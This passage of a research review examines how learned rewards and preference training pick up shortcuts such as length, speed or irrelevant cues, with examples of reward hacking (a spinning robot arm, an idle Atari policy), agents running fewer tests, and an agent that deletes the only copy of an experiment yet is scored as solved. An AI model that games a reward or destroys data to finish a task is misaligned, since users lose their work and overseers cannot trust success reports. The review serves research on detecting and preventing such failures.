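The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training runs, faster rotation correlated with slightly higher true reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. A policy can spin the arm far faster than in any of those runs, and at such speeds even a small weight was enough to outweigh everything else in the score. The network correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach in the test pairs, but it scored a folded and spinning arm above both.

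The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles close to the itch. Its learned reward put too much weight on the movement of two joints.

### Extra inputs, label noise and missing information

Tien and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time. They first removed inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and rotation speeds. Performance on Reacher improved almost in proportion to the number of inputs removed. Performance on Feeding did not improve, because its main shortcut used an input that the true reward also depends on.

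They also simulated four imperfect labellers. The first made random errors, mostly on close pairs, and mislabelled less than 3% of the data. The second flipped 10% of labels, the third gave less weight to early steps, and the fourth skipped pairs in which both runs were poor. Test accuracy stayed high while the resulting policies got much worse. The fourth labeller gave no wrong labels, so the missing comparisons presumably caused the damage. More pairs from the first labeller appeared to make policies worse, even though the share of wrong labels hardly changed and random errors should average out in a large data set.

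In another test, the reward network for Feeding received no information about where the food was. The robot trained on the learned reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4.0% of the time. A policy with the same restricted view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the task could be done without the missing information, which mattered for learning the reward.

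With full information, the learned reward in this comparison led to 97.3% success, far above the 60.3% in the main experiment. Measurements in the appendix suggest that this comparison used a larger network, which may have fixed most of the problem in Feeding. However, the researchers found no consistent benefit from a larger network in Reacher.

In Itch Scratching, by contrast, the network received all the information it needed to work out whether a scratch had occurred, but it had to combine contact, movement and force to do so. Success rose sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had scratched. A simple correlate can be easier to learn than the intended distinction even when the data contain both.

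### Why test accuracy gave no warning

Test pairs normally come from the same process as training pairs, so they contain the same correlations. Suppose 98% of feeding runs end with the spoon in front of the mouth and the rest end with it behind, and the true reward is higher the closer the spoon ends to the mouth. A reward equal to the spoon's signed position, which keeps increasing past the mouth, ranks every pair correctly if both runs end in front. That is $0.98^2\approx96\%$ of pairs, so its test accuracy is at least 96%, close to the 97.6% in the experiment. But a policy that maximises signed position puts the spoon behind the head every time. The network in the experiment was less extreme, since its policy still fed the person in most runs.

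A reward's accuracy is an average over the collected runs. Training a policy searches for the highest score anywhere, including in behaviour that no preference pair covers. If a reward is wrong in 1% of situations and gives its highest scores there, the policy will tend to end up in that 1%.

Tien and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true reward using EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that is zero when they are equivalent. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training runs (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the runs the policy later produced (0.707 against 0.598). In the noise tests, some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than networks with 98.5%.

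Low accuracy still signals a problem, and some failures can be detected in advance. When the network couldn't see the food, the distance between its reward and the true one was 0.684 on the training runs, compared with 0.165 when it had full information. High accuracy shows only that the model fits the kind of pairs it was given. A better test uses pairs in which the suspected correlate favours the worse run.

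### Correlates planted on purpose

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a set of six small grid tasks, each with a known correlate. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. An agent that walks to the goal and stops ends with still water, so a reward model can mistake still water for success. In the other three, the goal is usually in one place or the key to fetch is usually yellow. These patterns hold in 90% of training environments and disappear in testing.

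Their remedy, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), changes which comparisons people make. It estimates the reward model's uncertainty and selects the run whose rank would reduce that uncertainty most. A few comparisons place the run in an ordered list, and its position then implies a label against every other run on the list without further comparisons. Both methods in the table had the same number of queries, and each figure is an average over five random seeds.

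| Task | Standard training | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves in testing | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

Only one difference is significant at the 0.05 level. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how often a reward model learned the correlate instead of the goal. In a separate test with 25 seeds, standard training failed 6 times and IMPEC twice (p = 0.08). The method looks promising, but these results are weak evidence for it.

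Standard training became as consistent as IMPEC once it had 1,500 comparisons, five times IMPEC's 300 queries. Extra data could help because the correlation was imperfect. The water is also still when an agent stops somewhere other than the goal, and such runs show that still water does not itself earn the reward.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, the robot-arm study in which more comparisons barely helped standard methods, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task, so size and colour were perfectly correlated. A reward model for the picking task judged 98% of new pairs correctly when the colours stayed the same, but only 54% when they were swapped. When the model worked from camera images, swapping the colours reduced its accuracy from 83.3% to 16.7% on the picking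 task and from 100% to 5.3% on the pulling task. Scores that far below 50% mean that the model was following colour.

In the pushing task, a model that received positions and other state variables did not take the shortcut. It was still right 98.7% of the time after the swap, although colour and size had been just as perfectly correlated. A model that worked from images fell to 61%. So the form in which a model receives each feature affects which rule it learns, as the arithmetic with different units for counting steps suggested.

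As a remedy, the study attaches a reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each label. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents runs. Training makes that direction account for the preference and keeps the two runs' scores equal in all other respects. When the reward model was trained on picking and placing together, this raised its accuracy at colour-swapped picking from 60% to 82%, and policies trained on its rewards also succeeded more often. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy was 78%. A program wrote all the reasons, so the test didn't include vague or mistaken ones.

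### Length in simulated runs

The three main tasks of Tien and colleagues can't demonstrate a length shortcut, because all runs of a given task are equally long. Reacher runs never end early and last 50 steps by default, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. Feeding and Itch Scratching come from the simulator in *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), where each attempt lasted 200 steps. Chen and colleagues list a fragment length of 30 steps, so they probably trained their reward models on fragments of equal length too.

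Researchers have sometimes deliberately made runs the same length. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that many robot simulations end a run when the robot falls, which reveals that longer runs are better. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty.

A length shortcut did appear in Atari games, where runs end at different times. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) learned rewards from 12 ranked runs per game in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. In the shooting game Beam Rider, they noticed that better policies also survived longer, and suspected that the learned reward might include a small bonus for every step. To test this, they wrote a policy that does nothing, so its runs continue until the emulator stops them.

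| Policy | True score | Steps | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four partly trained policies | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 |

The idle policy received only about 0.001 reward per step, against 0.019 for the better policy, but its runs lasted 34 times as long. A tiny per-step constant can therefore dominate the total reward when runs differ enough in length.

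An agent trained on rewards from the same method still scored about 5,500 in Beam Rider, well above the 1,332 of the best ranked run. The learned reward had a serious flaw that ordinary training didn't expose.

In imitation learning, where an agent learns from examples instead of preference pairs, the constant has caused failures whether it was positive or negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested this in grid tasks. Agents whose rewards were always positive ran until the time limit and never learned the task, while those whose rewards were always negative finished sooner but often chose a wrong ending in a task with several possible endings.

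### Adding comparisons with the trained agent's runs

Comparisons that include the new agent's behaviour can correct a learned reward. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues tested an idle policy that never released the ball, yet its predicted reward was 41.2, against 13.9 for the best partly trained policy. They then added one idle run, ranked below the original 12 runs, and one run by a strong policy, ranked above them. The idle policy's predicted reward fell to −5.0, and the strong policy's rose from 98 to 607. The idle run was both long and worthless, a combination the original data lacked.

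Tien and colleagues had less success. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the earlier runs, and continued training. The policy remained poor even though test accuracy stayed high. They also penalised behaviour unlike the training runs, using a fixed classifier to detect it, but the agent exploited the classifier too, and performance got worse.

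*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) obtained better results by starting from a human-written reward and learning only a correction to it. Each comparison pairs a run by the agent that optimises the current reward with a run by a fixed reference policy. The training loss discourages changes on pairs that the human-written reward already ranks correctly. On other pairs, it mainly lowers the reward of the rejected run.

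In four simulations, covering traffic, pandemic policy, insulin doses and a grid of tomato plants, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning the reward from preferences alone, within the available number of comparisons. In the insulin task, however, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. The method also has an advantage over Tien and colleagues' networks because it starts with a written reward that is partly right.

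### From robots to language agents

The argument about test accuracy should apply to language agents, because it depends only on where the test pairs come from. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a similar causal diagram for language reward models, with response length as one of the features that should have no effect.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) showed directly that language reward models can learn such rules too. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods. In each training set, the other four always came from one category, such as fruit, so "choose whatever isn't fruit" always worked. On other categories, the model's accuracy was often about 20%, no better than guessing. The test didn't involve agent runs or later training on the reward.

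The failure rates from the robot studies don't carry over to language agents. The reward networks were small and had no prior knowledge, while a language model may already represent an idea such as "checked for a backup". The robot policies also started untrained and could move anywhere, whereas training usually keeps a language agent close to a competent reference model. This should make bizarre behaviour like the spinning arm less likely. But a language agent can exploit a preference for short runs through ordinary actions it can already take, such as deleting files without looking at them first.

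Removing the correlate from the input, which worked well in Reacher, is also harder with language agents, because a researcher can't delete length from a transcript the way they can delete joint speed from a list of numbers. Developers of language agents also usually lack a true reward to expose the failure. They can still use a weaker form of Tien and colleagues' check by asking people to compare the trained agent's runs with runs known to be good, then seeing whether the reward model ranks them the same way.

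## Training language agents on pairs of whole runs

Language agents usually complete more tasks after training on pairs of whole runs. For most experiments, researchers report only success or reward, so it is harder to tell whether the agents also learn an unintended rule such as "fewer actions is better". For a few, they also count steps, protective actions or software tests, and some of those counts rose or fell unexpectedly.

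### Expert runs paired with the agent's failures

Song and colleagues trained agents in three text-based environments. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a description. In ScienceWorld, it carries out school science experiments, and in ALFWorld, it does household chores. Every run ends with a reward from 0 to 1, which in ALFWorld is always either 0 or 1.

Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), starts by fine-tuning a model to imitate expert runs. The resulting agent attempts each training task once, and the researchers pair its run with the expert's. The run with the higher reward becomes the chosen one, and DPO then trains the agent on the pairs. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, average rewards (multiplied by 100) rose on every test:

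| Test | Imitation only | ETO |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | 53.0 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 60.0 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new variations | 67.2 | 72.4 |

The design builds in two correlates, since the chosen run always has the higher reward and is nearly always the expert's. GPT-4 produced expert runs for WebShop and wrote the reasoning that accompanies the expert actions in ScienceWorld, so the chosen runs contain its phrasing while the rejected ones contain a much smaller model's. The imitation stage narrows this gap, because the agent learns the expert's style before it produces any rejected runs. In WebShop, the agent's run could sometimes beat the expert's and be chosen, because GPT-4 runs needed a reward of only 0.7 to qualify as expert.

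The expert may also have known things the agent did not. In ScienceWorld, a search algorithm generated the expert's actions and GPT-4 added reasons for them afterwards. Such an algorithm may go straight to an object that an agent would have to look for. If so, the chosen runs contain less exploration than the agent needs, and training on the pairs would discourage exploration.

The paper gives no lengths for the rejected runs, so it is unknown whether the chosen runs were longer or shorter. Expert runs averaged 4.9 turns in WebShop, 14.4 in ScienceWorld and 10.1 in ALFWorld. Song and colleagues do describe the trained agent as more efficient, based on plots of selected ScienceWorld tasks in which its reward rose in fewer steps.

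In both of the ETO paper's worked examples, however, the ETO agent took more steps than the imitation agent. In the first, the task was to buy a hair treatment in the "3pc" option. The imitation agent bought the product in three actions without selecting the option and earned half the reward. The ETO agent selected the option first and earned the full reward in four actions. In the second, the task was to find an animal. The imitation agent chose a finger painting after three actions and failed, while the ETO agent went outside, found a frog egg and finished in seven. Two hand-picked examples are weak evidence about the average, but they show that an agent trained this way can still add a useful step.

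In a further experiment without the expert, Song and colleagues first trained a model on its own successful WebShop runs, which brought its average reward to 48.4, and then on pairs of its own runs, which raised it to 51.2. Both runs in each pair came from the same model, so the expert's style can't explain this gain. Pair training alone lowered the original model's reward from 17.9 to 12.5.

Repeating the cycle eventually hurt performance. In WebShop and ScienceWorld, rewards began to decline after the third round. In ALFWorld, the agent was worse than the imitation agent by the second round. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round uses the same expert runs and tasks. A growing reliance on the expert's style would produce the same decline, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

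### Why rejected runs grew harmful as they grew longer

Shi and colleagues used the same environments to test DMPO, their loss that gives early steps more weight and normalises for length. They noticed that agents fine-tuned on expert runs often repeated actions or wrote meaningless words. In their "noisy" setting, these runs served as the rejected ones. In the "clean" setting, the researchers removed them and used the agent's other runs. These are the average rewards with the Llama model:

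| Test | DPO, noisy | DMPO, noisy | ETO, clean | DMPO, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.685 | 0.724 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.611 | 0.617 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 0.474 | 0.433 | not tested | not tested |
| ALFWorld, new | 0.540 | 0.550 | not tested | not tested |

The team also tested a Mistral model in the noisy setting. Across the two models, DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, but its average advantage was only 0.006. Some of that could come from extra tuning, because DMPO has an additional hyperparameter, the discount, and the researchers tried ten values for it.

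Cleaning the pairs helped more than changing the loss. In WebShop and both ScienceWorld tests, removing the repetitive runs raised DMPO's reward by 0.033 to 0.105, while switching from DPO to DMPO on noisy pairs raised reward by 0.008 to 0.025.

Shi and colleagues then tested the effect of length directly. They sorted the noisy rejected runs from ScienceWorld into three groups by maximum length, with equal numbers of pairs in each, and trained a Mistral agent on each group. As the rejected runs got longer, the agent's reward fell rapidly with DPO but held steady with DMPO, which they credit to length normalisation.

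That explanation may be right, but DMPO also reduces the weight of late steps, and the two changes can't be separated by adjusting the discount. In a 30-step run, the share of the total weight that falls on actions after the tenth is 67% under DPO. Under DMPO, it is 27% with a discount of 0.9 and 0.1% with a discount of 0.5. In WebShop, the best discounts for noisy pairs were the smaller ones. Even as the discount approaches 1, the weight of step $t$ approaches

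$$\phi(t,T)\to\frac{T-t}{T}$$

so with steps numbered from 0, the last of 30 actions still counts a thirtieth as much as the first.

The rejected runs also don't isolate the effect of length, because they contained repeated actions and meaningless text, and a longer run has room for more of both. If the repetition comes late, DMPO gives it little weight whether or not length normalisation has any effect. A cleaner experiment would use long rejected runs without repetition, and compare DPO with a version that divides each run's score by its length but weights all its steps equally.

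The experiment measured reward, so it also doesn't show what the DPO agents learned. They may have learned to stop too early, or they may have become less likely to take sensible actions that happened to occur in long rejected runs, since DPO pushes down every action in a rejected run with the same weight. Counting the steps in the trained agents' own runs would help distinguish these explanations.

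### Phone agents and protective steps

Sometimes the user wants the extra steps in a run. In *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied phone agents for two kinds of user: privacy-first users, who want the agent to refuse unnecessary permissions, log out and clear its traces, and utility-first users, who want the task done with little friction. Annotators carried out each of 151 tasks both ways, producing 302 runs and about 8,200 steps.

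Both runs in each pair complete the task, so success doesn't predict the label. The same two runs also swap labels when the user changes. The privacy-first run often has extra steps, but it is chosen for one user and rejected for the other, so length can predict the label only when combined with the user's preference.

To compare the runs step by step, the researchers aligned them and filled the gaps in the shorter one with a placeholder meaning "no action". Their method, trajectory induced preference optimization (TIPO), then changes the DPO comparison at each position $t$:

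$$\hat z_t = m_t\,\alpha_t\,z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the usual DPO margin for that step. The weight $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is larger when the two actions differ more in how well they suit the user's privacy preference. The gate $m_t$ is 0 if the chosen run has only a placeholder at that position and 1 otherwise, so a protective action in the chosen run still counts when the rejected run has a placeholder there.

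The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters and compared its runs with the annotators' reference runs:

| Measure | Imitation only | DPO | TIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that match the reference | 65.2% | 65.3% | 65.6% |
| Protective actions for privacy-first users (higher is better) | 35.6 | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| Protective actions for utility-first users (lower is better) | 32.4 | 46.7 | 15.7 |

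Plain DPO reduced protective actions for the users who wanted them and increased them for the users who did not. A general preference for fewer actions doesn't explain this result, because it would have reduced them for both groups. The agent seems to have partly stopped adjusting its behaviour to the user's preference. The share of matching steps barely changed, which shows that an average over all steps can hide a change in the few that matter.

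Most of TIPO's improvement for privacy-first users came from the weights. Adding only the gate to DPO raised the protective score from 28.2 to 29.8, while adding only the weights raised it to 40.5. The weights depend on scoring rules for privacy-related actions, so the method gives the model direct information about the intended distinction. The gate also solves a problem that aligning the runs helped create. Song and colleagues' version of DPO sums over the actions in each run, so it needs no placeholders.

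These results are limited because Lin and colleagues measured whether steps matched a reference, not whether the agent finished the task. The test set also appears to be small. The paper reports how often an agent behaved clearly differently for the two users, and its percentages fit a set of 27 tasks. If that is the right number, TIPO's agent did so on 18 tasks and DPO's on 16.

### Training agents to be brief

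In the work on phones, a short run could be right or wrong depending on the user, whereas *DEPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats brevity as a goal in itself. The researchers train on single runs labelled desirable or undesirable, with a method called KTO, so their data are not strict pairs. But the labels correlate very strongly with run length. Desirable runs had to earn a higher reward and take fewer than 7 steps, while undesirable runs had to take more than 7. A language model then rewrote the agent's reasoning, and the researchers ensured that desirable runs used fewer tokens per step.

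DEPO adds a bonus to the score of each desirable run:

$$b(\tau)=\frac{\alpha_1}{\text{mean tokens per step}}+\frac{\alpha_2}{\text{number of steps}}$$

The experiments used WebShop and BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". Each cell below lists results for imitation only, KTO without the bonus, and DEPO, in that order. Tokens per step are mean tokens divided by mean steps.

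| Environment and model | Success (%) | Steps per run | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama | 47, 48, 50 | 6.4, 9.0, 7.8 | 132, 87, 81 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 44, 54, 56 | 6.3, 8.2, 7.7 | 160, 108, 94 |
| BabyAI, Llama | 77, 87, 88 | 13.1, 10.1, 9.3 | 64, 34, 35 |
| BabyAI, Qwen | 47, 58, 75 | 22.5, 22.8, 16.7 | 92, 53, 54 |

The agents learned to write less per step in all four cases, but they did not reliably learn to take fewer steps. In WebShop, both KTO and DEPO agents took more steps than the imitation agents, although every desirable run in the training data was shorter than every undesirable one. The imitation agents had copied runs of fewer than 7 steps, so there were few steps left to remove. In BabyAI, where the imitation agents took 13 to 23 steps on average, DEPO did shorten the runs.

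The bonus itself probably had little to do with this. It is a constant inside a logistic function, so it changes only how strongly a run pulls on the model. For a 4-step run with 40 tokens per step and both coefficients set to 3, the bonus is 0.825. With $\beta=0.2$, the pull at the start of training is proportional to

$$\sigma(0.165)\,\big(1-\sigma(0.165)\big)=0.248$$

compared with 0.250 without a bonus. The printed formula therefore makes the pull of a short run slightly weaker at first. The ablations also give the step bonus little support. When the Llama agent received only that bonus, its BabyAI runs averaged 12.5 steps, against 10.1 with no bonus at all. The choice of desirable runs, or chance variation between training runs, may explain more of the results than the bonus does.

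The Llama agent's success rate in WebShop rose from 47% to 50%, but its average reward fell from 0.79 to 0.72. If each success earned a reward of 1, the average reward for the unsuccessful runs fell from about 0.60 to 0.44. The agent's unsuccessful purchases matched the request less well, possibly because it checked fewer details. Chen and colleagues did not measure checking, so the cause is unknown.

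*Beyond Success and Failure* applies a milder preference for brevity to agents that operate desktop software. Its LACL-GUI method samples eight attempts at a task and raises the probability of the successful ones. Among these, a run ten steps longer than average receives about 26% less weight than an otherwise equal run of average length (a factor of $e^{-0.3}\approx 0.74$). Length never makes a failed run preferable to a successful one. The method uses reinforcement learning on groups of fresh runs, not training on a fixed set of pairs.

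The agent succeeded on 50.0% of 222 tasks, compared with 47.3% for the same approach without the length terms, a difference of six tasks. The researchers trained and tested on the same tasks and reported the best checkpoint, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would perform on new tasks.

Most of the reduction in length came from training on success alone. On tasks where all the agents had the same outcome, successful runs averaged 19.84 steps for the original model, 9.13 after training on success alone, and 8.19 with the length terms added. The removed steps could have been wasted clicks or useful checks. The benchmark's scripts evaluate the final result, and the paper doesn't report which steps the agents stopped taking.

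LACL-GUI could also discourage checks through the way it treats failed runs. It compares each failed run's screenshots with those of the shortest known success and penalises the run more for every step after the two diverge. An agent that opens an extra window to inspect something diverges at that point, so if it later fails for another reason, the training treats the inspection as the start of the failure.

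### Shorter training runs and fewer tests

Two results from coding agents show why shorter runs are a poor sign of better learning. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those with above-average reward. In one version, during training, a teacher model gave the agent hints that named the relevant file and function and described the necessary edit.

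During training, these hints shortened the agent's average run by 40.8%, from 32,212 tokens to 19,082, and raised its success rate. After the researchers removed the hints, the agent solved an average of 32.7% of tasks across three benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for an agent trained without them. With the benchmarks weighted by number of tasks, the deficit was 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 4.4). The interval accounts for variation between tasks but not for variation between repeated trainings, and each agent was trained only once.

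A plausible reason is that the hints let the agent skip finding the faulty code, which it then had to do without hints in the tests. The paper does not attribute the shorter runs to any particular behaviour. Hints that explained why a repair strategy works, without giving the answer, shortened runs by only 14.5% and led to a higher average score of 38.3%. For preference pairs, this is a reason to be wary of chosen runs that are short because their author already knew the answer.

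The same paper reports how often agents ran tests during training. Under ordinary GRPO, the average fell from 2.87 test executions per run early in the first pass through the tasks to 1.58 early in the second, a drop of 45%. The reward depended only on whether the final repair passed, with no penalty for length or tool calls. Yet the trained agent solved 47.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 42.2% for the original model.

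An agent can become more successful while checking its work less, even when no label favours brevity. The limit of 60 turns per training run may have contributed, since runs averaged 52 turns and each test takes a turn, but the paper does not establish a cause. Measuring how much training on pairs reduces checking would require a comparison agent, because some of the reduction might have happened without the pairs.

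### The missing test, and the closest substitute

*DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents* (2025) reports results that may reflect a learned preference for short runs. Its three DPO agents improved on the original model by 22% to 35% when limited to 15 steps per task, but only modestly when allowed 50. The paper suggests that errors accumulate over longer runs, especially if the training data favoured short ones. But agents that had just become more efficient would show the same pattern, because a tight step limit penalises slow agents most.

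A direct test would train two agents on pairs of runs meant to teach them to be careful. The careful run would be shorter in nearly all of the first agent's pairs, but in the second agent's pairs it would be shorter half the time and longer the other half. Both agents would then attempt tasks where care takes extra steps, like the second disk-space example. If the first agent skipped the check more often than the second, the length correlate would be responsible. No one seems to have published an experiment like this on language agents, for either length or the number of tool calls.

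There is therefore only indirect evidence that agents learn a "fewer actions is better" rule, and the evidence against it is incomplete. DEPO's WebShop results show that training on pairs in which the preferred run is very often the shorter one does not always shorten an agent's runs. However, those agents already took few actions, and the tests did not cover cases where the longer run was better.

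The nearest experiment changes a cue in the prompt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question. It was a tag resembling a web-index entry, a tag reading "REFERENCE", or an instruction about how to format the answer. They then gave the trained agent mathematics problems with and without the cue and measured how often it searched the web:

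| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Format instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school mathematics problems. The cues changed the search rate by less than half a percentage point before training and by at most 1.8 points after training without cues, so the association came from the training data.

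The shortcut was often not visible in accuracy. With the web-index tag, the agent searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was 83.0%, close to the 84.4% without the tag. The format instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

The shortcut did not always form. When Yang and colleagues added cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems, the agent made little extra use of Python on factual questions. Its accuracy had improved on factual questions during training but stayed flat on mathematics, so they suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. The meaning of the cues also mattered, because unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points when the programming cues were put on the factual questions instead.

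They also varied how consistently the format instruction accompanied questions that call for search. On DeepMath, the cue raised the search rate by 21.7 points when the association was perfect, 12.1 points at 90% and 11.7 at 80%, but had no effect at 70%. This suggests a threshold between 70% and 80%, but each figure comes from one training run with one cue, and any threshold could fall elsewhere for other features.

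The experiment shows that outcome-based training can teach a language agent to choose a tool for an irrelevant reason. It doesn't show that preference pairs teach agents to minimise steps or calls. The training rewarded single runs and lacked DPO's penalty for drifting from the original model. The cue was also in the task prompt, which both runs in a preference pair share, so it can't by itself predict which run won. A model could still learn to favour searches whenever the tag appears, if the chosen runs on tagged tasks contain more of them.

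Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by having a judge examine every tool call and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The cue's effect on searches fell to 0.2 points or less in most tests and never exceeded 0.3, and accuracy did not fall overall. But they told the judge to count double-checking as unnecessary. If an agent deletes files, the same penalty could discourage the backup check that the developers wanted to teach.

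## Experiments on which steps decide a run, and on pairs of shorter segments

DPO penalizes every action in a rejected run equally, which would be justified only if every action had contributed to the rejection. Researchers can test whether a step in a failed run did harm by having the agent continue many times from just before the step and from just after it, then comparing the success rates. If the rate is as high after the step as before it, the step did no measurable harm.

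### Restarting failed runs

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* applies this method to coding agents. If $h_t$ is the record of a run after $t$ steps, its prefix value is

$$V(h_t)=P(\text{success}\mid h_t,\ \text{steps remaining})$$

The harm done by step $t$ is the drop $V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t)$. A failed run ends with a value of zero, so its drops add up to the agent's chance of success at the start. Several steps can therefore share responsibility in different amounts. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop.

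To return to step $t$, the researchers started a fresh copy of the environment and repeated the recorded commands, comparing each reply with the original. This worked for 74% of the runs they tried, and they discarded the rest. The agent then continued with a new random seed, and the project's tests determined whether it succeeded. The researchers ran 8 continuations from every 5th or 10th step and searched between neighbouring points where the success rate fell by at least 0.25. They then raised the number of continuations to 32 on each side of the largest drop. Each failed run needed 331 continuations on average, about 55 of them only to test judges' opinions. The 47 runs in the main study needed 15,576 in total.

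The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. It usually looked harmless, since 81% of decisive steps only read something, compared with 75% of all steps. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class, and the success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. The study also identified a point of no return, after which the chance of success was below 15% with 95% confidence. This point came a median of 6 steps after the decisive step. In 60 failed runs by a second, weaker agent, the decisive step came at a median of 27% of the way through.

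The position of the decisive step in any one run is much less certain. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Even with 32 continuations on each side, a measured drop of 0.3 has a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so the agent's chance of success fell gradually. Continuations that start later also have fewer steps left, which by itself lowers $V$. When the researchers gave ten runs the full limit of 100 steps at every restart, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six. All 47 runs came from 21 tasks of medium difficulty, since the agent has no chance of success to lose on a task it always fails.

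By these figures, a failed run of 60 steps would have its decisive step at about step 17 and its point of no return at about step 23. DPO spreads the label over the whole run, so the 16 steps before the decisive one receive 27% of the downward weight. Many of those steps did no harm, and penalising them discourages good beginnings. The 37 steps after the point of no return receive 62%, although by then the run is nearly certain to fail, whether the agent tests its work sensibly or repeats itself. The label therefore contains little information about these later steps, yet they account for much of the length, tool calls and text that distinguish the run from a shorter successful one. The deciding mistake also came early in Zhao and colleagues' command-line runs.

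If the harm in gradual failures is spread over many steps, a label on the whole run is less misplaced, and training only on the decisive step would miss much of what went wrong. The study built curves only for failed runs, so it doesn't show which steps of a successful run deserve credit.

### Mistakes identified by people and judges

People can label steps without restarting the run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected human labels for 2,518 runs on coding, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in coding tasks and 5.3% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. If these rates held throughout a long run, about 5% of coding steps and 11% of terminal steps would be wrong, so labeling every step "rejected" would be a mistake for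 the large majority of steps.

A mistake does not always decide the outcome. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point. The second figure is broadly consistent with the gradual failures in the restart study, although the two studies define a turning point differently.

Judges are poor at finding these mistakes. The best of six located the human-labelled first mistake in fewer than a third of coding and terminal runs. The restart study gave four judges the same instructions and measured the success rate before and after each step they chose. The success rate didn't fall at 66% of those steps, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which don't count passive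 reading as a mistake, while most decisive steps were reads. The low accuracy still matters for training, because several methods that use smaller units ask a language model where a run went wrong.

Success rates also leave out harm that the task's tests don't check for. In one run described by Rahman and colleagues, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run was scored as solved. Comparing restarts from before and after the deletion would probably make it look helpful, since the freed space let the agent finish. The comparison could show the value of checking for a backup only if destroying data counted as failure.

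### Replacing one action in a failed run

Restarts can also supply training pairs. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) begin with an agent's failed runs. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions and scores them and the original. If the original scores low and an alternative scores high, the agent continues the run from the alternative. If that run succeeds, the alternative becomes the chosen action and the original the rejected one.

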